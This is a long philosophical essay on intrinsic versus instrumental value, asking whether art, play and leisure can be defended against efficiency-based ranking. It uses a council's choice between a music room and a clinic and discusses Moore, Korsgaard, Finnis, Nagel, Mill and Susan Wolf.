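# Can the intrinsic value of art, play and leisure be defended against evaluation by efficiency?

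## Value for its own sake and evaluation by efficiency

People sing in choirs, play chess and sit by rivers without needing any further result. Philosophers say such activities may have *intrinsic value*, the value a thing has for its own sake, and have argued since ancient Greece about what has it. Governments, charities and software increasingly rank activities by how much measured benefit each yields for its cost. The two ways of judging often agree, but when they don't, it is unclear how someone comparing costs should use the claim that a choir is good for its own sake.

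Suppose a town council owns an empty building and has £200,000 to fit it out, enough for a music room or a small clinic but not both. Its officers estimate that the clinic would give residents ten extra years of healthy life in total. The music room would give them two, by easing loneliness and getting people out of the house. The clinic therefore ranks higher, at £20,000 per healthy year against £100,000 for the music room. This is *efficiency-based evaluation*, which ranks activities by how much of some chosen output they give per unit of cost. Residents who want the music room might answer that it would also bring trade to the cafés nearby. They would then be claiming *instrumental value* for it, the value a thing has because it leads to something else that is good. Or they might answer that making music is worth doing whatever it does for trade or health, and the officers' ranking doesn't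 count that value.

Health, however, is more than a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) reproduces the American philosopher William Frankena's 1973 list of intrinsic goods, one of the longest available. It includes health and strength, as well as aesthetic experience, self-expression, and adventure and novelty. Play and leisure aren't named, but "activity" and "pleasures" could include them. The council may well be choosing between two things that are each good for their own sake, so a defender of the music room would be wrong to start from the claim that music is an end and medicine only a means.

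### What "for its own sake" means

Intrinsic value is usually explained by repeatedly asking why something is good. A clinic is good because it treats infections, and treating infections is good because it makes people well, so they can see their friends and enjoy the day. Eventually we reach something, such as enjoying the day, that is good without any further reason, though it is disputed whether the questions really have to stop. That final thing has intrinsic value, and the earlier things in the chain get their instrumental value from it. The same thing can have both kinds of value, as singing may be good in itself and also good for the lungs.

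Many philosophers have added the condition that a thing must be good when considered on its own. G. E. Moore, whose *Principia Ethica* (1903) set the terms of the modern debate, proposed imagining a thing "in absolute isolation" and asking whether its existence would still be good. On the strict view that goes with this test, as Hurka's survey *Value Theory* (2014) states it, a state's intrinsic goodness can depend only on its intrinsic properties, those that, like being round and unlike being loved, involve no relation to anything else. This is a problem for art, because it is hard to say what is left to judge in a song apart from the people who sing it, the tradition it belongs to and the occasion its composer had in mind.

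Christine Korsgaard argued in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983) that philosophers had conflated two distinctions. One is about how people value things, either for their own sakes (final goods) or as means (instrumental goods). The other is about where the value comes from, either the thing itself (intrinsic goods, in her narrow sense) or some other source (extrinsic goods). So people could sensibly value a thing for its own sake even if its value came from something else.

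Korsgaard's examples include mink coats, handsome china and "gorgeously enamelled frying pans", which people might choose "partly for their own sakes under the condition of their instrumentality". Nobody would have thought of making a frying pan without a need to cook. But she pointed out that people who want a mink coat won't exchange it for a plastic parka that keeps out the cold better. The owner of a beautiful pan presumably wouldn't exchange it for a dull one that fries just as well.

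Shelly Kagan went further in *Rethinking intrinsic value* (1998). Abraham Lincoln used a particular pen to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, which declared the slaves of the Confederate states free. Kagan suggested that the pen's continued existence, long after that use, might be good as an end precisely because of what the pen was once a means to: "The world is richer for the existence of the pen". If he is right, usefulness does not compete with value for its own sake and can even be the reason for it. A work song might be worth singing today partly because it once kept a crew hauling in time.

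The example closest to art comes from Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*. People may value an original painting for its own sake because it is the original, and it is the original because of its causal relation to the painter. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reject the objection that the painting is then only a means to feeling connected with the artist, since a wish for connection may explain how someone came to value a thing without being what they value in it. People who prize a wilderness because no human has touched it would still prize it if they could never visit, so contact with it can't be all they value.

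They also found a mistake in Korsgaard's reasoning that bears on a common way of belittling art. Even if music has value only because people care about it, it doesn't follow that music is good only for the sake of something outside it, such as their satisfaction. Chess has legal moves only because of human conventions, but a particular move is legal because of the position on the board. Similarly, human caring might give music its value even though the features people care about are all in the music.

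In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Miles Tucker thinks that nearly all the well-known examples fail. He argues that if the pen is good for its own sake, that is because it had instrumental value, and it had instrumental value because emancipation was good. Since "because" is transitive, the pen is good because something else is, and a value that depends on another value in this way is not final. He suggests that the pen's value to us is sentimental.

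The argument succeeds if a final good is by definition one whose value does not depend on the value of anything else. But that is a strong reading of "for its own sake". Someone can care about the pen itself, not for any further good, and still mention emancipation when asked why they care about this pen and not another. Tucker considers accounts that define final value by the attitudes it is fitting to have. He rejects them on the ground that caring about a thing for its own sake excludes caring about it because something else merits care, which is more or less the point in dispute.

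Defenders of music-making can stay out of much of this quarrel, since they are not defending a relic. In *From an Axiological Standpoint*, Tucker himself shows how to restate a good that depends on a condition by including the condition in the good itself. If a friendship is valuable only when it makes the friends happy, then the happy friendship is what is valuable as an end. If playing together is worthwhile only when people choose it freely, then freely chosen playing is what is worth having, and it could pass even Moore's test.

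However, a thing can be valued neither as a means nor for its own sake. *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (Langton, 2007) gives the example of Rudolph, who values his wedding ring for its association with his marriage. He doesn't value the ring for its effects, so it is not a means. He doesn't value it for its own sake either, since what matters to him is the marriage. A town might similarly want to keep an old bandstand for its associations. So a campaigner who shows that the music room is not merely a means has not yet shown that it has intrinsic value.

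Langton also distinguishes how people value a thing from the value it has. A miser foolishly values money for its own sake, and penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anyone discovered what it could do. So the residents' love of making music for its own sake is some evidence, but not proof, that making music is good for its own sake.

From here on, *intrinsic value* means value for its own sake, which Korsgaard calls *final value*, whether or not it depends only on a thing's internal properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia recommends the same convention. *Intrinsic value and intrinsic properties* quotes a passage in which Kagan also declines to reserve the phrase for value that depends only on internal properties. *Extrinsic value* is the value a thing has for the sake of something else that is good. It includes instrumental value and cases like Rudolph's ring.

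### Why efficiency cannot choose its own output

Efficiency is output per unit of cost. The council measured output in years of healthy life. If the officers instead count hours of music-making, and expect 8,000 of them before the room needs refitting, the music room costs £25 an hour and the clinic, which produces no music, comes last. The budget and the facts about both projects are the same, but the officers have chosen a different output, and they did not make that choice by calculating efficiency.

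Roland McKean (1953), an economist at the RAND Corporation, pointed out in his lecture *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* that every steam engine is 100 per cent efficient until someone specifies *useful* output, because all the energy that goes in comes out in some form. Even an engine that wastes most of its fuel may be an efficient way for its owner to make money.

McKean credited the emphasis on ends to Frank Knight of the University of Chicago. In *The Ethics of Competition*, Knight (1923) had ridiculed the proposal that technicians in each field should decide how much of society's productive power their field receives. He argued that military experts would use all of it for the army and navy, and that medical men "could usefully employ it all, and more, for health" (reprinted by the blogger DBx in *Quotation of the Day*, 2021). The same objection would apply to letting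 musicians decide how much should go to music.

Economists generally treat efficiency as value-neutral, as Van Staveren notes in *The ethics of efficiency* (2007). In *What could possibly be wrong with "efficiency"?*, Mintzberg (2017) gives the economist Herbert Simon's version, in which you decide what benefits you want and efficiency means getting them at the least possible cost. This is a reasonable definition, but in ordinary use people overlook the choice of benefits. Mintzberg observes that when people are told a restaurant is efficient, most think of the speed of service and few think of the food.

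Similarly, in health policy, the abstract of *Making the trade-off between efficiency and equity* defines efficiency as "maximising some index of health", which leaves open who picks the index. Le Grand (1990), in *Equity versus efficiency*, noted that efficiency and equity both rank high on most lists of welfare policy aims. But efficiency is a ratio, which makes it a strange aim. A council that wants efficiency still has to say what it wants more of for its money.

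The council might try to settle that by efficiency too, preferring healthy years to hours of music because they yield more enjoyment per pound. But somebody has then chosen enjoyment as the output. Unless each output is chosen for the sake of another without end, anyone who ranks by efficiency eventually relies on something they value for its own sake.

This helps the music room less than it may seem to, because an official who values only health for its own sake already meets the requirement. Things with intrinsic value can also still be costed. If two builders offer to fit out the same music room, one for £200,000 and one for £120,000, the people who care most about music have the most reason to take the cheaper offer.

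### Three claims behind the ranking

So an official who puts the music room below the clinic, and takes the ranking to settle the matter, is relying on more than arithmetic. Any of these claims might be at work:

- The means claim: art, play and leisure are good only as means to other things.
- The welfare claim: they are good only through someone's *welfare*, that is, only so far as they make a life go better for the one who lives it.
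- The measurement claim: only their measured benefits should count.

People who hold one often hold the others, and an argument that works against one of them can leave the rest untouched.

A defender has to answer the means claim by identifying something in playing or listening that is worth having apart from its results. Better evidence of results would not answer it. A trial that found lower blood pressure among choir singers would show that the choir has more instrumental value and give the council a good reason to fund it, but it would not affect the means claim.

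The welfare claim is easy to mistake for the means claim, but a person can accept it and deny that music is a means. If playing the cello is *part* of what makes a cellist's life go well, and not merely a cause of some other thing that does, then playing is good only because it is good for someone and is still good for its own sake. Whether this is possible depends on what welfare is:

- Hedonists hold that it consists in pleasure and the absence of pain.
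- Desire theorists hold that it consists in getting what one wants.
- Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, make a life go better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them.

For a hedonist, the cello is a means to pleasure, so the welfare claim implies the means claim. Moore found hedonism incredible because it implies that a world containing only pleasure is better than one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty. For a desire theorist, playing itself benefits a cellist who wants to play for its own sake. On an objective-list theory, playing can be one of the goods on the list. Korsgaard, in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, classes hedonism with the desire theories because both identify good ends by reference to someone's psychological state. This also makes them easier to apply using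 questionnaires.

The welfare claim is, in its general form, *welfarism*, the view that a thing is good only if it is good for some being. The philosopher Susan Wolf rejects it outright in the case of good art. But one can also accept welfarism and still object to adding up benefits across people, as the council does. Korsgaard takes this position in *Interview with Christine M. Korsgaard*. She believes that everything good must be good for some creature, and for that reason she thinks it makes no sense to add up goods across creatures. She grants that something good for both Jack and Jill is better than something good for Jack alone, but she objects when raising the total means taking something away from one of them. The clinic's ten healthy years are such a total, and to get them the council would take the music room from people who may never need the clinic.

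The measurement claim is as much about procedure as about value. An officer might privately think that music matters more than anything and still hold that public money should be allocated only on the basis of what an auditor can check. This view has some merit, because any applicant, including the clinic's backers, can claim benefits that nobody can verify. But the auditor checks *measured welfare*, the part of welfare that an indicator such as a life-satisfaction score or a health index records. The indicator is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they care about.

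In 1953, McKean wrote that analysts would like to maximise welfare, profit or utility, but have only a "proximate" indicator that they hope points the same way. To show how such an indicator can mislead, he told a story about a motorcycle policeman who judged a chase by how fast he was closing the gap. One day the driver ahead, who had secretly souped up his car, accelerated. The gap opened so suddenly that the policeman concluded his motorcycle had stopped, and got off to see what was wrong.

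A proof that music has intrinsic value would not answer the measurement claim, because the officer can accept the proof and still hold the claim. Evidence about particular indicators would bear on the claim, because it could show how much of what people get from a music room is reflected in the score, and whether they keep playing in the same way once the room's funding depends on that score.

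## Where the demand for justification stops

According to a very old argument, every justification ends with a reason that has no further purpose behind it. If an official keeps asking what a music room is for, the residents will eventually say something like "people enjoy singing together" and have no further argument to give. The clinic's doctors would also run out of arguments if the official kept asking them why it matters that people are well.

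### The regress argument

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, starts from the way one pursuit serves another. Bridle-makers serve riders, and cavalrymen serve the general, who wants victory. He then argues, in a parenthesis, that not everything can be like this. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. People choose some things for the sake of other things.
2. If they chose everything for the sake of something else, the series of purposes would go on for ever.
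3. If it went on for ever, "our desire would be empty and vain".
4. Our desire is not empty and vain.
5. So people choose at least one thing for its own sake.

Hume presents the argument as a conversation in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the first appendix to his second *Enquiry*. If you ask a man why he exercises, he will say that he wants to keep his health. If you ask why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. But he can't say why he hates pain, because he doesn't hate it on account of anything else. He might instead say that he wants health so he can do his job, that he does the job for money, and that money is "the instrument of pleasure". Hume thinks it absurd to ask for a further reason, since we can't want everything for the sake of something else.

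The second premise does not account for circles of purposes. A man might eat in order to work and work in order to eat, which never ends but involves only two purposes. The argument is easy to repair, because a man who cared about eating and working only as means to each other would be no better off than one with an endless list of purposes.

It is less clear why an endless series of purposes would make desire "empty". Someone who wanted money to buy a boat, the boat to reach an island, and so on without end, could still get the boat. But he would have no reason to, since each step is worth taking only if the next one is. In any case, nobody has infinitely many purposes in mind, so a real person's purposes either form a circle or come to an end.

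The argument shows that people want something for its own sake, but not that they are right to want it. A miser, for instance, wants money for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version about goodness instead of desire, like the chain of questions that led from the clinic to enjoying the day. That version deals with the miser, provided that whatever is good because of something else must ultimately get its goodness from something good in itself.

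Neither version shows that only one thing is chosen for its own sake, since different justifications may end in different things. Aristotle thought happiness was the chief good, but he allowed that people choose honour, pleasure, reason and virtue both for themselves and for the sake of happiness. So a woman can say that she sings because it makes her happy and still value singing for itself.

The argument's main limitation is that it does not show where the reasons stop. Hume's examples stop at pain and pleasure. Other examples might stop at a string quartet or a game of cards, but a defender of art or play needs a separate argument to show this.

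### Imagining a thing on its own

Aristotle counted as good in themselves the things that people pursue "even when isolated from others", such as sight and certain pleasures. He also said that people would choose pleasure and virtue even if nothing resulted from them. Similarly, choir members who would still come to rehearsals if singing did nothing for their lungs value singing as more than a means.

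In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore used his isolation test to find out what has value and not merely what people pursue. One of the two mistakes he thought it would prevent is supposing that whatever we can't do without must be good in itself. We need boilers, for example, but a world containing nothing else would be worthless.

The other mistake is to suppose that if part of a whole is worthless by itself, all the value must lie in the remaining parts. If an hour's enjoyment of a concert seems better than an equal quantity of pleasure without music or anything else in it, the enjoyment doesn't owe its value only to the pleasure. This could be true even if the pleasure is the only part that would be worth anything alone.

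Moore concluded that by far the most valuable things we know are the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects. He found this so obvious that he worried it would sound like a platitude. But he gave almost no value to a beautiful object that nobody perceives. He valued appreciation, which requires both an emotion that suits the object and an awareness of the qualities that make it beautiful. Someone who had the right feelings for Beethoven's Fifth Symphony but wasn't conscious of any notes would be missing something essential, and so would someone who heard every note but no melody or harmony. A drug that reproduced the feelings of a concert would therefore be a poor substitute for going to one.

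Play fits less well into Moore's two categories, personal affection and the appreciation of beauty. A game of chess can be beautiful, and the players can be fond of each other, but many good games are neither beautiful nor friendly. Moore doubted that anyone would think things outside these categories had nearly as much value.

Readers can apply the test to a universe that contains two people absorbed in a close game of draughts for an hour, and then nothing. Many people would probably say that this universe is better than an empty one. A hedonist will agree but attribute the difference to the players' fun, and someone who considers games a waste of time may see no improvement.

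The test can't settle a disagreement like that. It helps people exclude effects they might have been counting without noticing, but after that they have only their own judgement, and judgements differ. Moore, for example, thought freedom had no value in itself, while Frankena listed it as an intrinsic good.

### Finnis and self-evidence

The legal philosopher John Finnis gives play a much higher place. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980) he names seven basic goods. Tollefsen (2020), in *The Good of Play in John Finnis's Natural Law and Natural Rights*, lists them as life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion. Finnis regards these goods as self-evident. All deliberation about what to do starts from them, so they cannot be derived from anything more basic. He writes that "each one of us can see the point" of performances that have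 no point beyond themselves.

If Finnis is right, play has the same standing as life itself, and an official who asks for a further reason in one case but not the other should explain why. But it is hard to say exactly what is self-evident. In a postscript to the 2011 second edition, he offered a "more adequate and accurate characterization" of this good as excellence in performance for its own sake, whether in work or in play.

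Tollefsen admits that this sounds odd as a description of children playing, but defends it by pointing out that even a tea party with an imaginary friend has rudimentary rules, which a child can follow well or badly. He may be right, but a description that was offered thirty-one years later and needs an argument is hardly self-evident. It is more plausible that people can see that play has something worth having before they can say what it is, just as they can see that a joke is funny. Even then, a council choosing between a playground and a poker league can't use self-evidence to decide how much of this good each would provide.

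Finnis also thought that self-evidence left something to explain. In his last chapter he worries that, without some larger explanation, a thoughtful person will see the basic values as "merely relative to us". He gives a theological answer, describing living reasonably as cooperating with God in a game that has no point beyond itself. This doesn't resolve the worry for readers who don't share his theology.

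### Stopping at the exhibition

Nagel (1971), in *The Absurd*, answers the complaint that life is pointless because we study to earn money, earn money to stay alive, and die anyway. He argues that justifications end repeatedly within a life, which is not a single series in which each activity serves a later one. Taking aspirin for a headache, seeing the work of a painter one admires, and stopping a child from touching a hot stove are all reasonable without further justification.

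The aspirin and the stove are matters of health and safety, and few people would ask what they are for. Someone who accepts them without further justification, but wants the exhibition to serve a further purpose, needs a reason to treat it differently. It isn't enough to say that every reason needs another reason behind it. As Nagel points out, if that were true, no reason would justify anything, including the one that person hopes to hear.

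Still, he gives the exhibition as an example without arguing for it. Later in the essay he says that our whole practice of justification rests on habits "that we should not know how to defend without circularity". *Life Absurd?*, a chapter about the essay, finds an apparent contradiction in what he says about justification.

The two claims can be reconciled if they answer different questions. Within ordinary life, the exhibition needs no further reason. It looks arbitrary only to someone who steps back from all human concerns, and to that person, taking the aspirin looks arbitrary too. Nagel says we can even ask why we should take trouble over our own comfort, so his doubt gives a council no reason to favour the clinic. Tollefsen is inclined to think that this outside view doesn't exist, because whoever is reflecting is always a human being.

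The visitor to the exhibition may still have a great deal to say about why she is going, such as how this painter handles snow or why the late portraits are so unnerving. "Why go?" can mean "what will it lead to?" or "what is good about it?", and she has run out of answers only to the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about pleasant experiences, which may be good because they are pleasant without getting their goodness from some further good. Residents who say only that music is good for its own sake are giving up arguments they could have used.

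### What makes valuing something appropriate

One family of theories explains value through answers of the second sort. On the *fitting-attitude* account, a thing is good if it merits a favourable attitude such as admiration or desire. It is good for its own sake if it merits that attitude for its own sake, and instrumentally good if it merits the attitude for its effects. *The Strike of the Demon* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 2004) traces the idea back at least to Franz Brentano in 1889.

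T. M. Scanlon's version, from 1998, is the *buck-passing* account. He holds that the reasons to value a thing are properties other than its goodness, and that to call it good is only to say that it has such reason-giving properties. The account passes the buck from a song's goodness to, say, its harmonies.

Brand Blanshard objected that this gets things backwards, because it is fitting to value something *because* it is good. A. C. Ewing thought the reason to value a thing lay in its "concrete, factual characteristics". Ewing's view fits the way people recommend music. They tell you to listen to what the bass does in the second verse, rather than just announcing that the record is good.

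Scanlon added that different valuable things call for different responses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* explains. A piece of music and a friendship merit different treatment, so understanding a thing's value often includes knowing how to value it as well as how much. A council that asks only how much good the music room would do still needs to ask whether it should aim to produce as much music as possible or look after the choir it already has.

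These accounts let a defender of play do more than insist that it has intrinsic value. She can describe what happens in a good game and ask whether it merits the players' absorption, though someone still has to judge that it does.

The accounts also face the *wrong-kind-of-reason problem*. Roger Crisp imagined an evil demon who will inflict severe pain on you unless you prefer a saucer of mud. You then have an excellent reason to prefer the mud, but that doesn't make the mud any better. Some reasons for valuing a thing have nothing to do with whether it is valuable, and anyone who explains value through reasons needs a way to exclude them.

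This can happen without demons. Suppose doctors found that people who love music for its own sake live two years longer than people who only use it to relax. That would be a good reason to try to love music, but a reason of the wrong kind, because it shows that loving music is useful without showing that music deserves to be loved.

Derek Parfit's distinction between reasons that come from the object and reasons that come from the attitude doesn't seem to solve the problem. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen change the example so that the demon demands admiration for himself. His readiness to punish us is then a fact about the object of our admiration, but it doesn't make him admirable. They find another proposal more attractive, that a reason of the right kind must both justify the attitude and be what the person values the thing *for*. The melody of a Schubert song could meet this condition,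 but the two extra years don't, since someone who loves the song doesn't love it for prolonging her life. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen also found special cases in which this proposal seems to fail, and they ended up unsure whether the problem has a solution.

In *Fittingness First*, McHugh and Way avoid this problem by taking fittingness as basic, instead of explaining it as having sufficient reason for an attitude. They can then say that the demon's threat gives us a reason to admire him without making admiration fitting. But this means they can't use reasons to explain what fittingness is. Someone who doubts that a game of draughts merits anyone's absorption will get little help from being told that fittingness is basic.

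### Doubts about intrinsic value itself

The American pragmatist John Dewey thought it a mistake to look for a timeless list of things that are good for their own sake. The world keeps changing, so the solution to one problem causes the next, and an end in one context is a means in another. For example, a teenager might learn the piano to get into a band, and later join bands to keep playing the piano.

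But this shows only that ends change, not that there are none. If singing is worth doing for its own sake for the choir's members now, it doesn't have to be an end for everyone at all times. And if Dewey is right, officers who treat healthy years as the permanent measure of output are also wrong to treat an end as fixed.

Monroe Beardsley went further and argued that all value is extrinsic. He rejected the premise, required by the regress argument about goodness, that a thing can have extrinsic value only if something else has intrinsic value. He also claimed that even if something had intrinsic value, we could never know it, so the idea could play no part in our reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that even if we can't know whether anything has intrinsic value, it doesn't follow that nothing does. That is true, but a council still can't act on a value that nobody can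 detect.

If Beardsley were right, the residents could no longer say that the officers' ranking leaves out a special kind of value. They would have to argue instead that music leads to goods the officers haven't counted. But nobody could claim intrinsic value for health either. The argument about desire would also be unaffected, since people would still want some things without any further purpose.

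### Why not stop at pleasure?

A hedonist can accept the regress argument and add that the reasons always stop at pleasure or the avoidance of pain, as they do in both of Hume's examples. If you ask the visitor why she came to the exhibition, she will probably say she enjoys it.

The hedonist has as much right to end the demand for justification at pleasure as anyone has to end it at paintings. But the regress argument gives no support to the further claim that only pleasure is good for its own sake. Hume goes straight on to call virtue an end, desirable "without fee and reward". He adds that it is desirable for the immediate satisfaction it gives, which a hedonist will take as a concession.

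It also isn't obvious that the visitor's enjoyment is a separate product of her visit, as relief is a product of aspirin, because her enjoyment consists partly in looking at the pictures. She would lose nothing by replacing the aspirin with another pill that relieved her headache just as well, but if she replaced her visit with a pill that gave her the same pleasure, she would miss the exhibition. The hedonist can reply that she would miss nothing of value. Moore's comparison of pleasure with whole enjoyments was supposed to settle this disagreement, but people who think about it carefully still disagree.

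A more sophisticated hedonist can agree with almost everything an art lover says. People who pursue only pleasure tend to get less of it, which philosophers call the *paradox of hedonism*. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out that a hedonist therefore has reason to care about things such as knowledge or freedom for their own sakes, while believing that only pleasure is good for its own sake. A hedonist could care about painting in the same way.

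So the fact that people love art for its own sake is no evidence against hedonism, even if loving it that way makes them happier. Someone who disagrees with this hedonist has to say that looking at the paintings *merits* people's love, and that this love is more than a useful habit. Nobody can tell from the visitor's behaviour which of them is right, because she would go to the same exhibitions either way.

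### Whether upbringing explains it

What seems to need no further reason may depend on what one's parents thought. A child of opera-goers may find it obvious that an evening at the opera is well spent, while a child whose household treats games as idleness may find it just as obvious that games are a waste of time.

This didn't trouble Aristotle. He thought that only people raised with good habits from childhood could profit from lectures on ethics, and that they already have the starting points, or can easily get them, without at first needing the reasons for them. That works if their upbringing was good, but they can't use the convictions it produced to check whether it was.

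On the other hand, most people learn arithmetic from adults too, and that doesn't make it less sound. Musical training lets people hear things that are really there, such as a change of key. Other listeners can check that the key changed, but they can't check in the same way whether the change is worth listening for.

Finnis remarks that an anthropologist would notice play as a "large and irreducible element in human culture". This gives the defence of play some support, because something so widespread is hard to attribute to one kind of upbringing. It gives less support to a defence of opera, and it doesn't show that play is good, since people presumably compete for status just as widely. The hedonist is in a stronger position here, because nobody has to teach a child to dislike pain.

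*Non-cognitivists* would say there is no fact here that an upbringing could teach someone to get right or wrong. They think value judgements express attitudes or make recommendations, so that "singing is good" means, on the crudest version, something like "hooray for singing!" They can still distinguish intrinsic from instrumental value. One resident may cheer for singing itself and another only for its effect on blood pressure. If singing turns out to have no such effect, only the second resident has a reason to stop cheering.

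## Whether good art is good only because it benefits someone

If art is good only because it improves people's lives, a council can compare a song with a vaccination just by knowing how much each improves them. The two classic attempts to rank the arts this way both measure improvement in terms of pleasure.

### Push-pin and poetry

Push-pin was a children's game in which players flicked pins across each other's pins. Jeremy Bentham wrote in *The Rationale of Reward* that, prejudice apart, the game "is of equal value with the arts and sciences of music and poetry", and that if it gives more pleasure, it is more valuable. He added that everybody can play push-pin, while only a few people enjoy poetry. John Stuart Mill later misquoted him as making the milder claim that "quantity of pleasure being equal, push-pin is as good as poetry".

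Bentham judged the arts by their effects as well as by the pleasure they give. In *The Rationale of Reward* he praises them for keeping people away from drink, slander and gambling, and he worries that poetry stirs up dangerous passions. He thought the Russian minister Potemkin was better occupied playing solitaire than reading the *Iliad*. He attacked critics such as Joseph Addison, who had mocked acrostics and puppet shows, for spoiling people's fun without improving anyone's taste. A council officer who prefers string quartets to bingo would have had to show Bentham that the quartets gave more pleasure or did more good afterwards.

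But Bentham's view gives little support to the residents who want a music room. He thought rich nations had no need to spend public money on the arts of amusement, since individuals would always pay for them in proportion to the pleasure they got.

In *Utilitarianism*, Mill (1861) accepted that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things desirable as ends, but he held that some kinds of pleasure are better than others. To compare two pleasures, he would ask people who have experienced both. If almost all of them prefer one, it is the more desirable. If they wouldn't give it up for any quantity of the other, its quality is so much higher that quantity hardly matters. Mill was sure that these judges would choose a life that used their higher faculties, even if it left them less content, and he thought it better to be "Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied".

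Many people who know both poetry and television choose television after work. Mill attributed such choices to weakness of character, or to loss of the capacity for the higher pleasure, which he called "a very tender plant". Years of dull work can indeed stop someone reading. But if choosing television is itself the evidence that a person has lost the capacity, no qualified judge can ever prefer it to poetry. Mill's test is also about giving up a pleasure for good. Someone who would never give up poetry may still reasonably want to watch television tonight, so the test gives little guidance on how to spend the next hour or the next £200,000.

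Moore argued that Mill had contradicted himself, because if the quality of a pleasure counts, then something besides pleasure must be good as an end. Vergara (2011), in *Bentham and Mill on the "Quality" of Pleasures*, replies that critics have misread the word "quality". Mill had written elsewhere that a gallon of water and a gallon of wine differ in quality, without meaning that either was better. This is a fair point about the word, but in *Utilitarianism* Mill goes on to say that some pleasures are better.

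Moore's charge still seems hasty. Only wines can enter a wine competition, but the judges don't have to rank them by volume. Similarly, it could be true that only pleasures are good and that some kinds are better than others. It is harder to explain what makes the pleasure of poetry better. If the answer is that the poem is beautiful or perceptive, then the poem's merits seem to make the pleasure better, and those merits are not pleasures.

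### Whether anyone needed Gerrit Dou

Wolf (2010), in *Good-for-nothings*, argues that welfarism gets the value of art wrong. One of her examples is Gerrit Dou, a seventeenth-century Dutch painter. Suppose he had become a chemist. He might have been just as happy, and with so many other Dutch masters at work, the people who bought and studied his paintings would have found other paintings that pleased and taught them as much. Possibly nobody would have been worse off. Yet anyone who looks closely at Dou's work will think it would have been "a great shame" if he had never painted.

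Dou's paintings have delighted people, so they have been good for someone. Wolf accepts this, but distinguishes two ways of benefiting people. A man who pulls a drowning child out of the sea benefits the child in what she calls the Ordinary Sense, even if somebody else would have jumped in. He benefits the child in the Robust Sense only if the child would otherwise have been worse off. A good dermatologist helps her patients in the Ordinary Sense, but if other doctors wanted her job, she may not have helped them in the Robust Sense.

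Someone comparing costs normally wants to know about robust benefit, meaning how much worse off people would be without the thing in question. If the church hall already has a piano and free evenings, for example, a new music room adds little. By this measure, most individual paintings have a value close to zero for their viewers. Wolf also believes that a world with no art would be impoverished, which is consistent because each painting would matter more to its viewers as the others disappeared. So an official can be right that a town would hardly miss one Dou, but that doesn't show how good the painting is.

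In *On Susan Wolf's "Good-For-Nothings"*, Ben Bramble defends welfarism with two replies. The first is that almost every great work has a special connection with somebody. His example is the harpist Joanna Newsom, whose songs he loves. If she had never picked up a harp, he would have heard someone else on the radio and almost certainly liked them much less. She also led him to other folk musicians.

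This may well be true of Bramble and Newsom. But without Newsom, Bramble might have found another favourite a year later, and it is hard to know how often people's favourites are irreplaceable. For Dou, who had many talented competitors, Wolf's guess seems at least as good as Bramble's.

His other reply, that a welfarist doesn't need robust benefit, is better. Trollope's *Barchester Towers* gives you different pleasures and insights from George Eliot's *Middlemarch*. If you never read the Trollope, you miss a benefit available nowhere else, even if your life goes just as well overall. Similarly, someone who spent her twenties in Naples instead of Lisbon might have been equally happy and still have missed what Lisbon offered. This explains why it would have been a shame if Dou had become a chemist, even if nobody had been worse off on balance.

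Bramble wins this exchange, and Wolf had half conceded the point by granting that Dou's paintings are good for people in the Ordinary Sense. But his view creates a problem for a council that ranks projects by total welfare. If losing Dou's paintings would deprive people of a kind of benefit without lowering anyone's total welfare, the council's figures will not include the loss.

Wolf considers one more way to find a robust benefit in Dou's career. Art depends on a community of painters, buyers and critics, which even a minor painter helps to sustain, and nobody can tell in advance which painters will become great. She agrees that this justifies becoming an artist. But it justifies bad artists about as well as good ones, so it can't explain what is good about Dou's paintings in particular.

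### *Middlemarch* and *The Da Vinci Code*

Wolf's more important argument is that the benefit people get from art doesn't explain its value. If it did, art that benefited people more would be more valuable. People seem to enjoy Dan Brown's thriller *The Da Vinci Code* more than *Middlemarch*, since they read it more avidly and recommend it more to their friends, but *Middlemarch* is the more valuable book.

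A welfarist can say that *Middlemarch* benefits its readers in some further way, perhaps by developing their minds. Wolf then asks how we know which kinds of mental development are good for us, since people also learn from celebrity gossip and baseball statistics. She suspects that any convincing answer will mention what makes *Middlemarch* a better novel, such as the subtlety of its characters and its insight into society. If so, the novel benefits us because it is good, rather than being good because it benefits us. She borrows the philosopher Robert Adams's phrase "enjoyment of the excellent" for this part of a good life, and argues that we often have to identify what is excellent before we can say that enjoying it is good for us.

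Bentham would have denied that *Middlemarch* is more valuable than the thriller if it gives less pleasure. Wolf admits that we might eventually give up such judgements, but she doesn't think we should do so just to save a theory. So her example has no force against someone who honestly thinks the thriller is the better book.

Bramble agrees that contact with great works is especially good for us, and argues that a hedonist can explain this by pleasure alone, though he doesn't commit himself to hedonism. He relies on a *felt-quality* theory, which holds that an experience's pleasantness depends only on what it feels like to have it. Sales and recommendations show what people want, which may be a poor guide to what feels best. The pleasure of a thriller is easy to notice because your palms sweat, but the pleasure of being absorbed in a great novel may be greater and much harder to notice.

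Bramble supports this with the case of a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who had lost his sense of smell. The man had never thought about it before, but without it he found his whole world "suddenly radically poorer". Bramble thinks that even harrowing works can give deep pleasure. Ingmar Bergman's *Scenes from a Marriage* is no fun to watch, but it takes viewers out of their own lives, makes them think, and lets them release painful feelings. He denies that a great work offering no such pleasure is among those that seem especially good for us.

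Bramble also proposes that pleasures of a new kind add far more to a life than repeated ones. He says a life spent watching sitcoms and drinking beer every night goes wrong because it lacks new pleasures, even if the person never tires of it. Lesser novels mostly repackage the same pleasures, while great ones are original and so offer pleasures that readers can't find elsewhere.

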